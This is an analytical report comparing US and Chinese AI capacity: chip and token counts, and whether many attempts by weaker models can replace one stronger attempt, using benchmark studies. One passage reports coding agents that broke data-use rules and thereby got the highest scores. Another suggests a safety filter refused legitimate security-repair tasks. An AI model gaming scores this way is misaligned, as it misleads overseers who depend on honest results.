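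Memory is the main reason it doesn't. An AI chip normally needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese manufacturers will supply enough of it for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory, and most of the others depend on a foreign stockpile that Epoch expects to run out this year. Even the CloudMatrix relied on foreign parts. SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that Taiwan's TSMC had made the processors for most of its chips and Huawei was using memory from Samsung.

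Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), accepts that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but argues that it can't replace chips China doesn't have. The AI Futures Project likewise argues that a country needs the power only once it has the chips, and expects the United States to find enough power through 2028.

Huang's argument works better for running models than for training them. Inference often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Huawei is less far behind on that measure. At an assumed price of $20,000, its Ascend 950DT offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its 2026 output would be about 1.4% of Nvidia's by memory bandwidth and about 0.5% by processing power. Both shares are tiny, but the difference between them shows that comparisons in H100-equivalents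 can understate what Huawei's chips contribute to inference.

Power could matter more around 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### What the token counts measure

China's National Data Administration put the country's average use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in late March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). This was up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that daily use exceeded 500 trillion by June.

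Use grew more than 3.5-fold in three months, much faster than China could have added chips. TechNode cites AI agents as a cause, because they repeatedly read the same context, call tools and process the results. A change in what officials count may also have contributed.

*Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, examines the problem of counting tokens. At its 2026 I/O conference, Google said its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, was processing about 19 billion tokens a minute, or some 28 trillion a day. All of Google's products together processed 3,200 trillion a month, or 107 trillion a day, almost four times the API figure.

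OpenAI's figure of 22 trillion tokens a day is a narrow count because it covers the company's API but not ChatGPT. It comes from OpenAI's statement in April that the API handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute. ByteDance reports 180 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao models, and Huxiu suspects that this is a broad count, like China's national total. If so, the comparable figure is Google's 107 trillion. Huxiu found no broad figures for OpenAI or Anthropic.

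It is tempting to turn these totals into workers. At the 0.8 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for a day of human work, they give:

| Count | Tokens per day | "Workers" |
|---|---|---|
| China, national total (June 2026) | 500 trillion | 62 to 625 million |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | 180 trillion | 22 to 225 million |
| Google, all products | 107 trillion | 13 to 134 million |
| Google, API only | 28 trillion | 3.5 to 35 million |
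| OpenAI, API only (April 2026) | 22 trillion | 2.8 to 28 million |

The estimate that China had 62 to 625 million AI workers in June is too high, even at the low end. The rate used to convert tokens into workers comes from software tasks that GPT-5 completed, but the national token total covers every kind of use, by models of every size, including bad answers. The total probably also includes text that models read, much of it more than once. If stored prompts made up 85% of the total, as they do for agents on OpenRouter, only 75 trillion tokens would be new, and the estimate would fall to between 9 and 94 million workers.

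China may still get more tokens out of each chip. Huxiu suggests that American companies sell fast responses at high prices, while Chinese companies favor cheap, high-volume service. Processing requests in large batches raises a chip's total output. China could therefore be producing more tokens than the United States despite being well behind in chips, but there is no way to tell without a broad count of US tokens.

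### Why the rival with more copies is mostly hypothetical

China has weaker AI models than the United States and fewer chips to run them on. Even if many weak copies can match a few strong ones, that helps China only if it can run more copies. The United States doesn't have to run its strongest model on every task. It can use its own smaller models or Chinese ones, since most leading Chinese companies publish their weights. With six times as many chips, it could run six times as many copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro as China could.

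Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.6 on Blackwell chips comes to about 13,000 trillion tokens a day, counting both the text that coding agents read and the text they write. That is roughly 27 times China's national total for June. Real systems would fall well short of this, but the estimate shows that token use is a poor measure of how many copies of a model a country could run.

If running many copies of a weak model is the best way to do some kind of work, the country with more chips can also run more copies. A rival can run more only if that country uses its chips for something else or loses its lead in chips.

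Training also uses chips. Suppose the United States has six times as many chips as China, spends 44% of them on inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, and runs only a strong model that needs four times as much compute per token as China's. If China used all its chips for inference, it would have about 1.5 times as many copies running at the same speed. If China also kept 56% of its chips for training and experiments, the United States would have 1.5 times as many. With 16 times as many chips as China, the United States would have more copies in both cases. Which country has more copies therefore depends partly on their chip stocks, which are uncertain. If China had more, the United States could still overtake it by switching some of its chips to a model that needs less compute.

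Restricting release also means that few copies of a developer's strongest model are at work, while anyone can run as many copies of an open-weight model as their chips allow. Patel described how Anthropic held back its Mythos model for a time so that American companies could fix their software first.

American AI companies also use a large part of their capacity to serve other countries. According to 80,000 Hours, ChatGPT has more than 760 million weekly users. That is over twice the US population, so most of them must live elsewhere. Serving users abroad adds to OpenAI's revenue but not to the AI labor available to American companies and agencies.

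China could also concentrate its chips on one field. If it had one-sixth as many chips as the United States and devoted 30% of its inference capacity to that field, it would run more copies of the same model there than the United States would if the US share were less than 5%. If China had one-sixteenth as many chips, the US share would have to be below 2%.

IFP estimated that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China could cut the US advantage in computing power produced in 2026 to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold.

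A large drop in the cost of running Chinese models could do the same, and efficiency is one of the Chinese industry's main goals, as Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026. But if a Chinese company publishes an efficient model, the United States can run it on its larger stock of chips, and the ratio of copies stays the same. China would gain an advantage in numbers only if the company kept the model private and American developers couldn't match its efficiency. Some Chinese companies do keep models private. Alibaba, for example, offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API.

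## When many attempts can replace one better attempt

A model that solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, provided the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Researchers also write this as pass@k. Suppose the stronger model succeeds with probability *q* in a single attempt. Setting the coverage equal to *q* and solving for *k* gives the number of attempts the weaker model needs:

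*k* = ln(1 − *q*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

If each attempt occupies one copy for the same length of time, *k* is the substitution rate for a single task, as long as a verifier picks out the correct answer. Against a stronger model that succeeds 60% of the time, the formula gives:

| Weaker model's success rate per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 4.1 |
| 5% | 18 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 916 |
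| 0% | no number is enough |

When *p* is small, the number of attempts needed is close to 0.92 ÷ *p*, so a model that is a tenth as likely to succeed on each attempt needs about ten times as many.

### The break-even price

If the rival runs all its attempts at once, it pays for all *k*. The weaker model is then cheaper only if the stronger one costs more than *k* times as much per attempt. *k* is about 4 in the 20% case and about 91 in the 1% case.

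The rival pays less if it makes one attempt at a time and stops when it succeeds. It always makes the first attempt, makes the second with probability 1 − *p*, the third with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on up to *k*. The average number of attempts is the sum of these probabilities, which equals the coverage divided by *p*. Since the coverage equals *q*, the average is *q* ÷ *p*. This is also the break-even price ratio, which is 3 in the 20% case and 60 in the 1% case. Comparing models by the cost of a finished task, as *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) does, gives the same ratio.

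Checking answers also costs money. Suppose a weaker model costs one unit per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a stronger model costs ten units and succeeds 60% of the time. If checking is free, a correct answer costs 5 units from the weaker model and 16.7 from the stronger one. If each check costs 3.5 units, a correct answer costs 22.5 units from either model. If each check costs more than 3.5 units, the stronger model is cheaper because it produces fewer wrong answers to check. Running a test suite often costs almost nothing, but having a person spend ten minutes reading an answer usually costs far more than the attempt did.

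Extra attempts can add little time when chips have spare capacity. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared eight parallel attempts by a coding model with 7 billion parameters to a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Tests supplied with each task were used to choose among the eight. The small model essentially tied on one benchmark and won on the other three, and it finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster. The chips processed the eight attempts as one batch, so together they took much less than eight times as long as one. This works best on a device that serves a single user. A data center already fills its batches with other people's requests, so a country that is short of chips can't count on having spare capacity for extra attempts.

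### Repeated attempts in practice

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which was then weaker and much cheaper than the leading American models, on real issues from open-source software projects. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt.

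When all the models ran in the same agent software, DeepSeek's model with five attempts per issue beat the leading models with one. It solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51 and GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

This was a good result for the weaker model, but far below what the formula predicts. If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving each issue on every attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of the issues and 250 would have solved practically all of them.

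### Why copies of a model fail together

The formula went wrong because 15.9% is an average over issues of very different difficulty. DeepSeek's model solved some nearly every time and others almost never. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out the correct calculation, which applies the formula to each task separately and then averages the results. This gives lower coverage than applying the formula to the average success rate, unless all tasks are equally hard.

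Copies of one model have the same parameters and therefore the same blind spots. If one copy fails, the task is probably hard for that model, and the next copy is more likely to fail too. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent fixed real bugs in 60% of its first attempts (268 of 449), but only 30% of the time when it simply tried again after a failure. In *RetryRoute* (2026), which tested image editing across 50 combinations of model and judge, a retry after a failure succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as a first attempt.

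Wrong answers that look different can have the same cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a programming problem on which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the programs had the same underlying fault, and 11 of the 34 came from a single model.

Different models also share some blind spots, though fewer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of coding requests. All ten models failed 44 of them on the first attempt. If the models had failed independently, the expected number would have been 0.2. Still, switching models helps more than repeating one. In the image-editing study, one model's success rate fell from 73% to 44% on requests that another model had just failed, which is still a useful rate. A rival with several different models should therefore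 spread its attempts among them instead of running more copies of the best one.

### American and Chinese models on the same repairs

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, tested eleven current models on 250 tasks in computer security. They planted vulnerabilities in real open-source software and gave each agent an hour to find and repair them, without saying what they were or how many there were. A repair passed only if it blocked the researchers' attacks and the software still worked. Each agent made four independent attempts per task. These are the results for the five Chinese models and two of the American ones:

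| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of four | Price of one attempt | Price of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 | $7.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 | $15.48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 | $0.16 |
| Hy4 Preview | 47.3% | 64.4% | $0.43 | $1.72 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 45.4% | 64.8% | $2.06 | $8.24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 64.0% | $0.96 | $3.84 |
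| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 | $2.32 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt but led by 0.8 points when one success in four attempts was enough. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, passing all four attempts on 138 tasks, compared with 92 for DeepSeek's model. But retries help on tasks that a model passes only some of the time, and DeepSeek's model had 92 of those, compared with 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

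Based on the published counts, two attempts with DeepSeek's model would solve roughly 67% to 69% of the tasks, more than GPT-6 Astra solves in one attempt. The substitution rate between these two models is therefore below 2 on this benchmark. The two DeepSeek attempts together cost 8 cents.

The rate is about 4 for the other four Chinese models, since each reaches around 64% with four attempts. The simple formula, applied to their single-attempt success rates, predicts that fewer than two attempts would be enough. So correlated failure more than doubles the number of copies needed here.

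Only DeepSeek's model is much cheaper. Four attempts with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost as much as one with GPT-6 Astra, and four with Qwen 3.8 Max cost more than twice as much. Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra at half the price. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how many chips each attempt occupies.

Another possible reason GPT-6 Astra gained little from retries is its safety filter. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the filter refused the request, and a filter that blocks a task once will probably block it again. It isn't clear how often the filter refused.

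The leader can also retry. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks over four attempts, more than any Chinese model in the test. Comparing many weak attempts with one strong attempt helps estimate a substitution rate, but the stronger side wouldn't limit itself to one attempt at a task it cared about.

### When the checker makes mistakes

The four-attempt figures all assume that someone can tell which of the four repairs works. The researchers could, because they had planted the vulnerabilities and written attacks to test the repairs. A company looking for unknown flaws in its own software has no such test.

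Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, the checker accepts 60 correct answers and 2 wrong ones from 100 attempts, so about 97% of the accepted answers are right. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the checker accepts 1 correct answer and about 5 wrong ones, and the share that are right falls to about 17%.

Making more attempts doesn't change this percentage, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. With a perfect checker, the weaker model could match the stronger model's 60% after 91 attempts, but with this one it never can. It would need a checker that accepts fewer than about one in 150 wrong answers. Rejecting correct answers is less harmful, since a rival can make up for them by generating more.

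Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They had models of different strengths write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. In a task to return the positive numbers from a list, for example, a faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For several models, even the accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap.

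A passing answer is more likely to be wrong if it took many attempts to find. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where more of the passing answers are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues compared four models under the assumption that a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model.

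Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derived a similar result for a simplified statistical model. If the judge's preferences are close enough to the truth, more attempts keep reducing the error. If they are far off, there is a best number of attempts, and beyond it the judge increasingly picks answers it wrongly prefers. Halder and Pehlevan then saw the same effect with small language models on school mathematics.

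Choosing the highest-scoring attempt can also reward cheating. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 584 times on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Fewer than 5% of runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, but those runs had the highest scores. Keeping the best of a few attempts worked reliably only after the researchers removed the runs that broke the rules.

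The kind of verifier therefore matters a great deal to a country that relies on the quantity of AI labor. A proof checker, which is a program that confirms every step of a formal mathematical argument, accepts essentially no wrong proofs, so a million failed attempts waste only the money spent on them, and one success is enough. Software tests also take little compute, but they cover only the cases someone thought of, so they favor quantity only up to a point. For a task with an unclear goal, such as drafting a negotiating strategy, there may be no test at all. A person or another model then has to judge every draft, which costs more and leads to more errors, and the judge may have no clear standard for a good answer. A stronger model is worth more for these tasks because more of its drafts are good.

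Some work allows only one attempt. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and reset the company's records before each attempt. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 solved 48% all 20 times. A real company can't process the same refund 20 times and keep the best result unless it first builds a copy of its systems to practice on.

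### Can a weaker model check its own answers?

Where no outside test exists, the rival can use its own model to choose among the attempts. Brown and colleagues found that this lost most of the benefit of repetition. When a small Llama model went from 100 attempts at each mathematics problem to 10,000, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which their selection methods, such as taking the most common answer, picked the right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

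Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, separated the ability to find an answer from the ability to recognize it. Their tasks required an agent to use a computer's command line for jobs such as repairing a software project or setting up a service. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite with 100 tasks and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89. Two small 9-billion-parameter models (Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B) and one large model (Zhipu's GLM-5.2) each made 32 independent attempts at every task.

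With a perfect verifier, repeated attempts closed much of the gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 led by 17.7 points when each model had one attempt (72.8% against 55.1%) and by 8 points when each had 32 (92% against 84%). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B needed all 32 attempts to reach 61.8%, about what GLM-5.2 achieved with one.

The researchers then took the perfect verifier away. They showed each model the written log of every attempt by Qwen3.5-9B, asked it to score how likely the attempt was to have succeeded, and kept the attempt with the highest score:

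| Method | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, Qwen3.5-9B chooses | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 chooses | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

Working alone, the small model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 12 to 14 points from 32 attempts but stayed well behind a single attempt by GLM-5.2. It didn't catch up even when GLM-5.2 judged its attempts. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful.

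Replacing one attempt by GLM-5.2 with 32 by a 9-billion-parameter model also takes about seven times as much computation if all attempts are equally long, since GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion active parameters per token.

Tmax-9B did better when a stronger model chose among its attempts. Based on the shares that Suvarna and colleagues report, Tmax-9B would solve about 76% of TBLite if it made 32 attempts at each task and GLM-5.2 chose among them, slightly more than GLM-5.2 solves in one attempt. If Tmax-9B chose for itself, it would solve about 62%. So a rival with many copies of a weak model could gain a lot from running a few copies of a strong one as judges, if it has access to one.

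These results probably understate what the best Chinese models could do against American ones. The gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and GLM-5.2 is much wider than a lag of six to eight months. The judges also read only logs, while a better verifier could run its own tests on the finished work. But the main experiments used agent software designed for small models, which may have favored the smaller model. In a separate test with other software, GLM-5.2 averaged 84% on TBLite, the same as Tmax-9B's coverage over 32 attempts.

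Tests that a model writes itself only partly help it choose among its attempts. Galanti and colleagues had a compressed 7-billion-parameter model make 50 attempts at each task in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It solved 67.9% of the tasks when the benchmark's tests were used to choose among the attempts, but 53.5% when tests it had written were used. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% in one attempt. Many correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on the smaller model's tests, so no method of choosing based on those results could have told them apart.

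Strong general-purpose models are not reliable judges of long work either. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six of them judge AI agent runs that people had already checked by hand. On 600 software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. The reported rates imply that 54% of the runs it accepted were good, compared with 49% of all runs. GPT-5.5 was much stricter and rejected more than half of the good runs, but about 71% of those it accepted were good. The stricter judge is better for a rival that can make many attempts.

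A judge doesn't have to be large, however. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters, on about 1,900 runs in which people had labeled each step as correct or incorrect. Scout then chose among several attempts at each task:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
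| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the large gain there amounts to seven or eight more solved. Most of Scout's training runs came from that kind of task. On SWE-bench Verified, another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose almost as well as Scout, at 77.4%. On biology data analysis, which wasn't in its training, Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

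Scout makes relying on many attempts a more promising strategy, because it suggests that a country can get a good verifier without first building a frontier model. Scout was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-4B, although it learned from explanations written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The attempts it chose among came largely from strong agents, so it is still unknown whether Scout would help as much with a weak agent, whose attempts are mostly wrong.

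### Tasks that weaker models never solved

Every study with enough attempts found tasks that the weaker models never solved. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts on 39 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Tmax-9B did so on 34. In the study by Galanti and colleagues, 500 attempts produced no correct program for 57% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. Brown and colleagues ran eight older models from the Pythia family 10,000 times on each problem in a set of contest problems, and no model solved any of them. In CWE-bench, all eleven models failed all four attempts on 20 tasks. In *BOBA*, all ten models failed all eight attempts on 19 chains.

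A run of failures can't show that a model's success rate is zero. If we rule out only rates that would make *n* failures in a row less than 5% likely, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is 9% after 32 failures, 0.6% after 500, and 0.03% after 10,000. Four failures are weak evidence, since a model that succeeds half the time would still fail four times in a row on one task in 16.

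Such rare successes do occur. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, succeeded in only 0.02% of its attempts at the same kind of contest problems, but it solved 7.1% of the problems when given 10,000 attempts at each. In a test with 32 attempts per problem, it would have looked almost unable to solve them.

However, the remaining tasks can take far more attempts. On the software issues that Brown and colleagues used, the unsolved share fell from 70% after five attempts to 44% after 250. *More Bang for the Buck* shows that the unsolved share should eventually shrink as a power of the number of attempts. If the curve through those two points continued, halving the unsolved share to 22% would take about 300 times as many attempts, or some 80,000 per issue.

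A task may also remain unsolved because it is faulty. In the same study, a larger Llama model solved all but one of the school mathematics problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the official answer to the remaining problem was wrong. A model can also appear to solve a problem by guessing. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters gave the right final answer to 57% of a set of harder problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, but many of those answers were probably lucky guesses. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic scores were higher than scores from manual checking, no matter how many answers the researchers generated.

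In most of these tests, each copy also started from the same instructions and had no information about earlier attempts. A rival could vary the instructions, give copies the error messages from failed attempts, or have copies divide the work, so it may still be able to complete a task that simple repetition can't.

A long run of failures gives a minimum for the substitution rate. On a task that involved setting up a server with login tokens, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Even if Qwen3.5-9B's true success rate were 9%, it would take about 18 copies to match one copy of GLM-5.2, and it could be that no number of copies would be enough. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate of its chance of success before starting was 88%, the same as GLM-5.2's estimate for itself. A country that relies on weaker copies may therefore make many attempts at a task before it learns that adding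 more copies won't help.

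## Long tasks and teams of agents

Small differences in per-step reliability have larger effects on longer tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, because 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only 0.6%, so it needs about 62 times as many full attempts to finish the same number of tasks.

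Almost all of this disadvantage disappears if something catches each error at once and the model repeats only the step that went wrong. The stronger model then takes 101 steps on average and the weaker one 105, or about 4% more. If checks come less often, the weaker model needs (0.99 ÷ 0.95)<sup>*m*</sup> times as many steps, where *m* is the number of steps between checks:

| Steps between checks | Steps taken by the stronger model | Steps taken by the weaker model | Ratio |
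|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 105 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 111 | 167 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 165 | 1,300 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 273 | 16,890 | 62 |

The model also has to be able to return to the step before an error. If every error forces it to start again from the first step, even when it notices the error immediately, the stronger model takes 173 steps on average and the weaker one about 3,360, or 19 times as many. An agent that writes software can go back by restoring a copy of its files saved after each step, but some actions, such as sending a customer the wrong email, can't be undone.

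So the substitution rate on long tasks depends less on their total length than on the longest stretch of work that nobody can check or undo.

### How models fail on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation around and asked how long a task a model can finish. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, the length at which its success rate falls to *s* is

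*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 13 steps. At the same success rate, the task can be about 69 steps long if the model is right 99% of the time, and 693 if it is right 99.9% of the time. A small improvement on short questions can therefore allow a model to do much longer work.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones. Combining the outputs of parallel copies didn't reproduce the gain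 from a larger model, which is a disadvantage for a country that hopes to make up for smaller models by running more copies.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Reasoning models didn't have this problem. In a single turn, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. By the formula, that is roughly one error in every 145, 620 and 3,000 steps, so all three models would score above 99% on a test of single steps.

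An AI agent's failure rate may fall as a task goes on. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need for the task, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Later analyses fitted curves with a falling failure rate, and Ord changed his mind. With the steepest decline fitted to leading models, the same agent would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks.

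But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task. Agents fail early on hard tasks, so the longest runs are mostly on easy ones, and the failure rate appears to fall over time even if it is constant within every task. (Differences in difficulty between tasks are also why repeated attempts help less than the simple coverage formula predicts.) Running the same task many times would be a better test.

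### Kremer's O-ring model and the million-step test

Economists met this problem long before AI agents existed. Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled production as a chain of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, expected output is

*y* = *n* × *B* × (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>*n*</sub>)

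where *n* is the number of tasks, *B* is output per worker if everyone works perfectly, and each *q* is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's task on average. Because the qualities multiply, halving them at just two tasks cuts output by 75%.

Kremer's model assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one within a single chain, so it isn't evidence that numbers can't replace skill. Firms can still copy the whole chain as often as they like. In the 100-step example, a rival could run 62 chains of weak workers for every chain of strong ones.

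Whether that helps depends on what *q* stands for. If it is each worker's 95% chance of doing the task perfectly, a few of the weak chains will produce a perfect product. If instead every worker reliably loses 5% of the value, all 62 products are nearly worthless. Their calculated values add up to that of the stronger chain's output, but this doesn't help a buyer who needs one good product.

In Kremer's model, firms group workers of similar skill because a careless worker wastes more when teammates are careful. Firms with better workers also make products that require more tasks. For AI labor, this suggests giving the longest chains of tasks to the strongest model.

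More agents can help even within a single chain of steps if someone can check each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that typically made about one mistake per 1,000 moves. Working alone, it would almost certainly have failed within the first few thousand moves.

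The system gave each move to fresh copies of the model, which were given only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It accepted a move once that move had three more votes than any other. It also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from a copy whose reasoning had gone wrong. The system made more than one million moves, all of them correct.

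If the right move competes with one wrong alternative, a required lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

By this formula, the 99% model from the start of this section needs a lead of four votes to have at least a 95% chance of finishing the million-step puzzle without an error, and the 95% model needs a lead of six. The 99% model then needs about 4.1 answers per move and the 95% model about 6.7, which is only 1.6 times as many. If each copy had to make several moves before a vote, the computation needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves per vote, because copies rarely agree on a long sequence.

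However, the puzzle is close to ideal for this method. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and cut the work into tiny steps, each with one right answer. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. The mistakes were nearly independent, and in two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. Independence matters because voting would confirm a mistake that most copies make. One move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting, so some mistakes do tend to repeat. Most work doesn't come with a correct plan, and a weaker model may fail to make one.

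Kremer also considers work done in stages, where workers can notice a spoiled product and stop working on it but can't repair it. The best workers should then come last, because a mistake at a late stage destroys more earlier work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he did the face and hands. A country with many weak AI copies and a few strong ones could likewise give the early stages to the weak copies and the last stages to the strong ones.

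### Do agents notice their own errors?

Rahman and colleagues conclude from their work on verifiers that long tasks fail more because the agent can't see its first error than because errors are frequent. The agent builds on that error and can't recover. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method that helps somewhat. It returns the agent to an earlier state but lets it remember what went wrong, which raised average success by up to 6.57 points. The timing is difficult, because intervening too early cuts off approaches that would have worked, and intervening too late lets the error affect more of the work.

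Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested how this plays out in long software projects. Their benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps with a budget of two to four hours per step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Every step starts from the code the agent itself left behind. Hidden tests grade each step, and an agent solves the task only if it passes them all. Nine models made four runs at each task. These are the results for the three Chinese models and two of the American ones:

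| Model | Steps passed | Tasks solved in one run | Tasks solved in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

The best model passed more than half of the steps but finished fewer than a fifth of the tasks. Compounding widened the gap between models, but much less than the simple formula predicts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 1.6 times as many steps as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and solved 2.8 times as many tasks. If success on each step had been independent of the others, Opus would have solved only about 1% of eight-step tasks, which would still have been 40 times as many as DeepSeek's model.

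The steps weren't independent. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. The gap probably comes partly from bad code left by the failed step and partly from some projects being harder than others. To separate these causes, researchers would have to start each step from a correct solution, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

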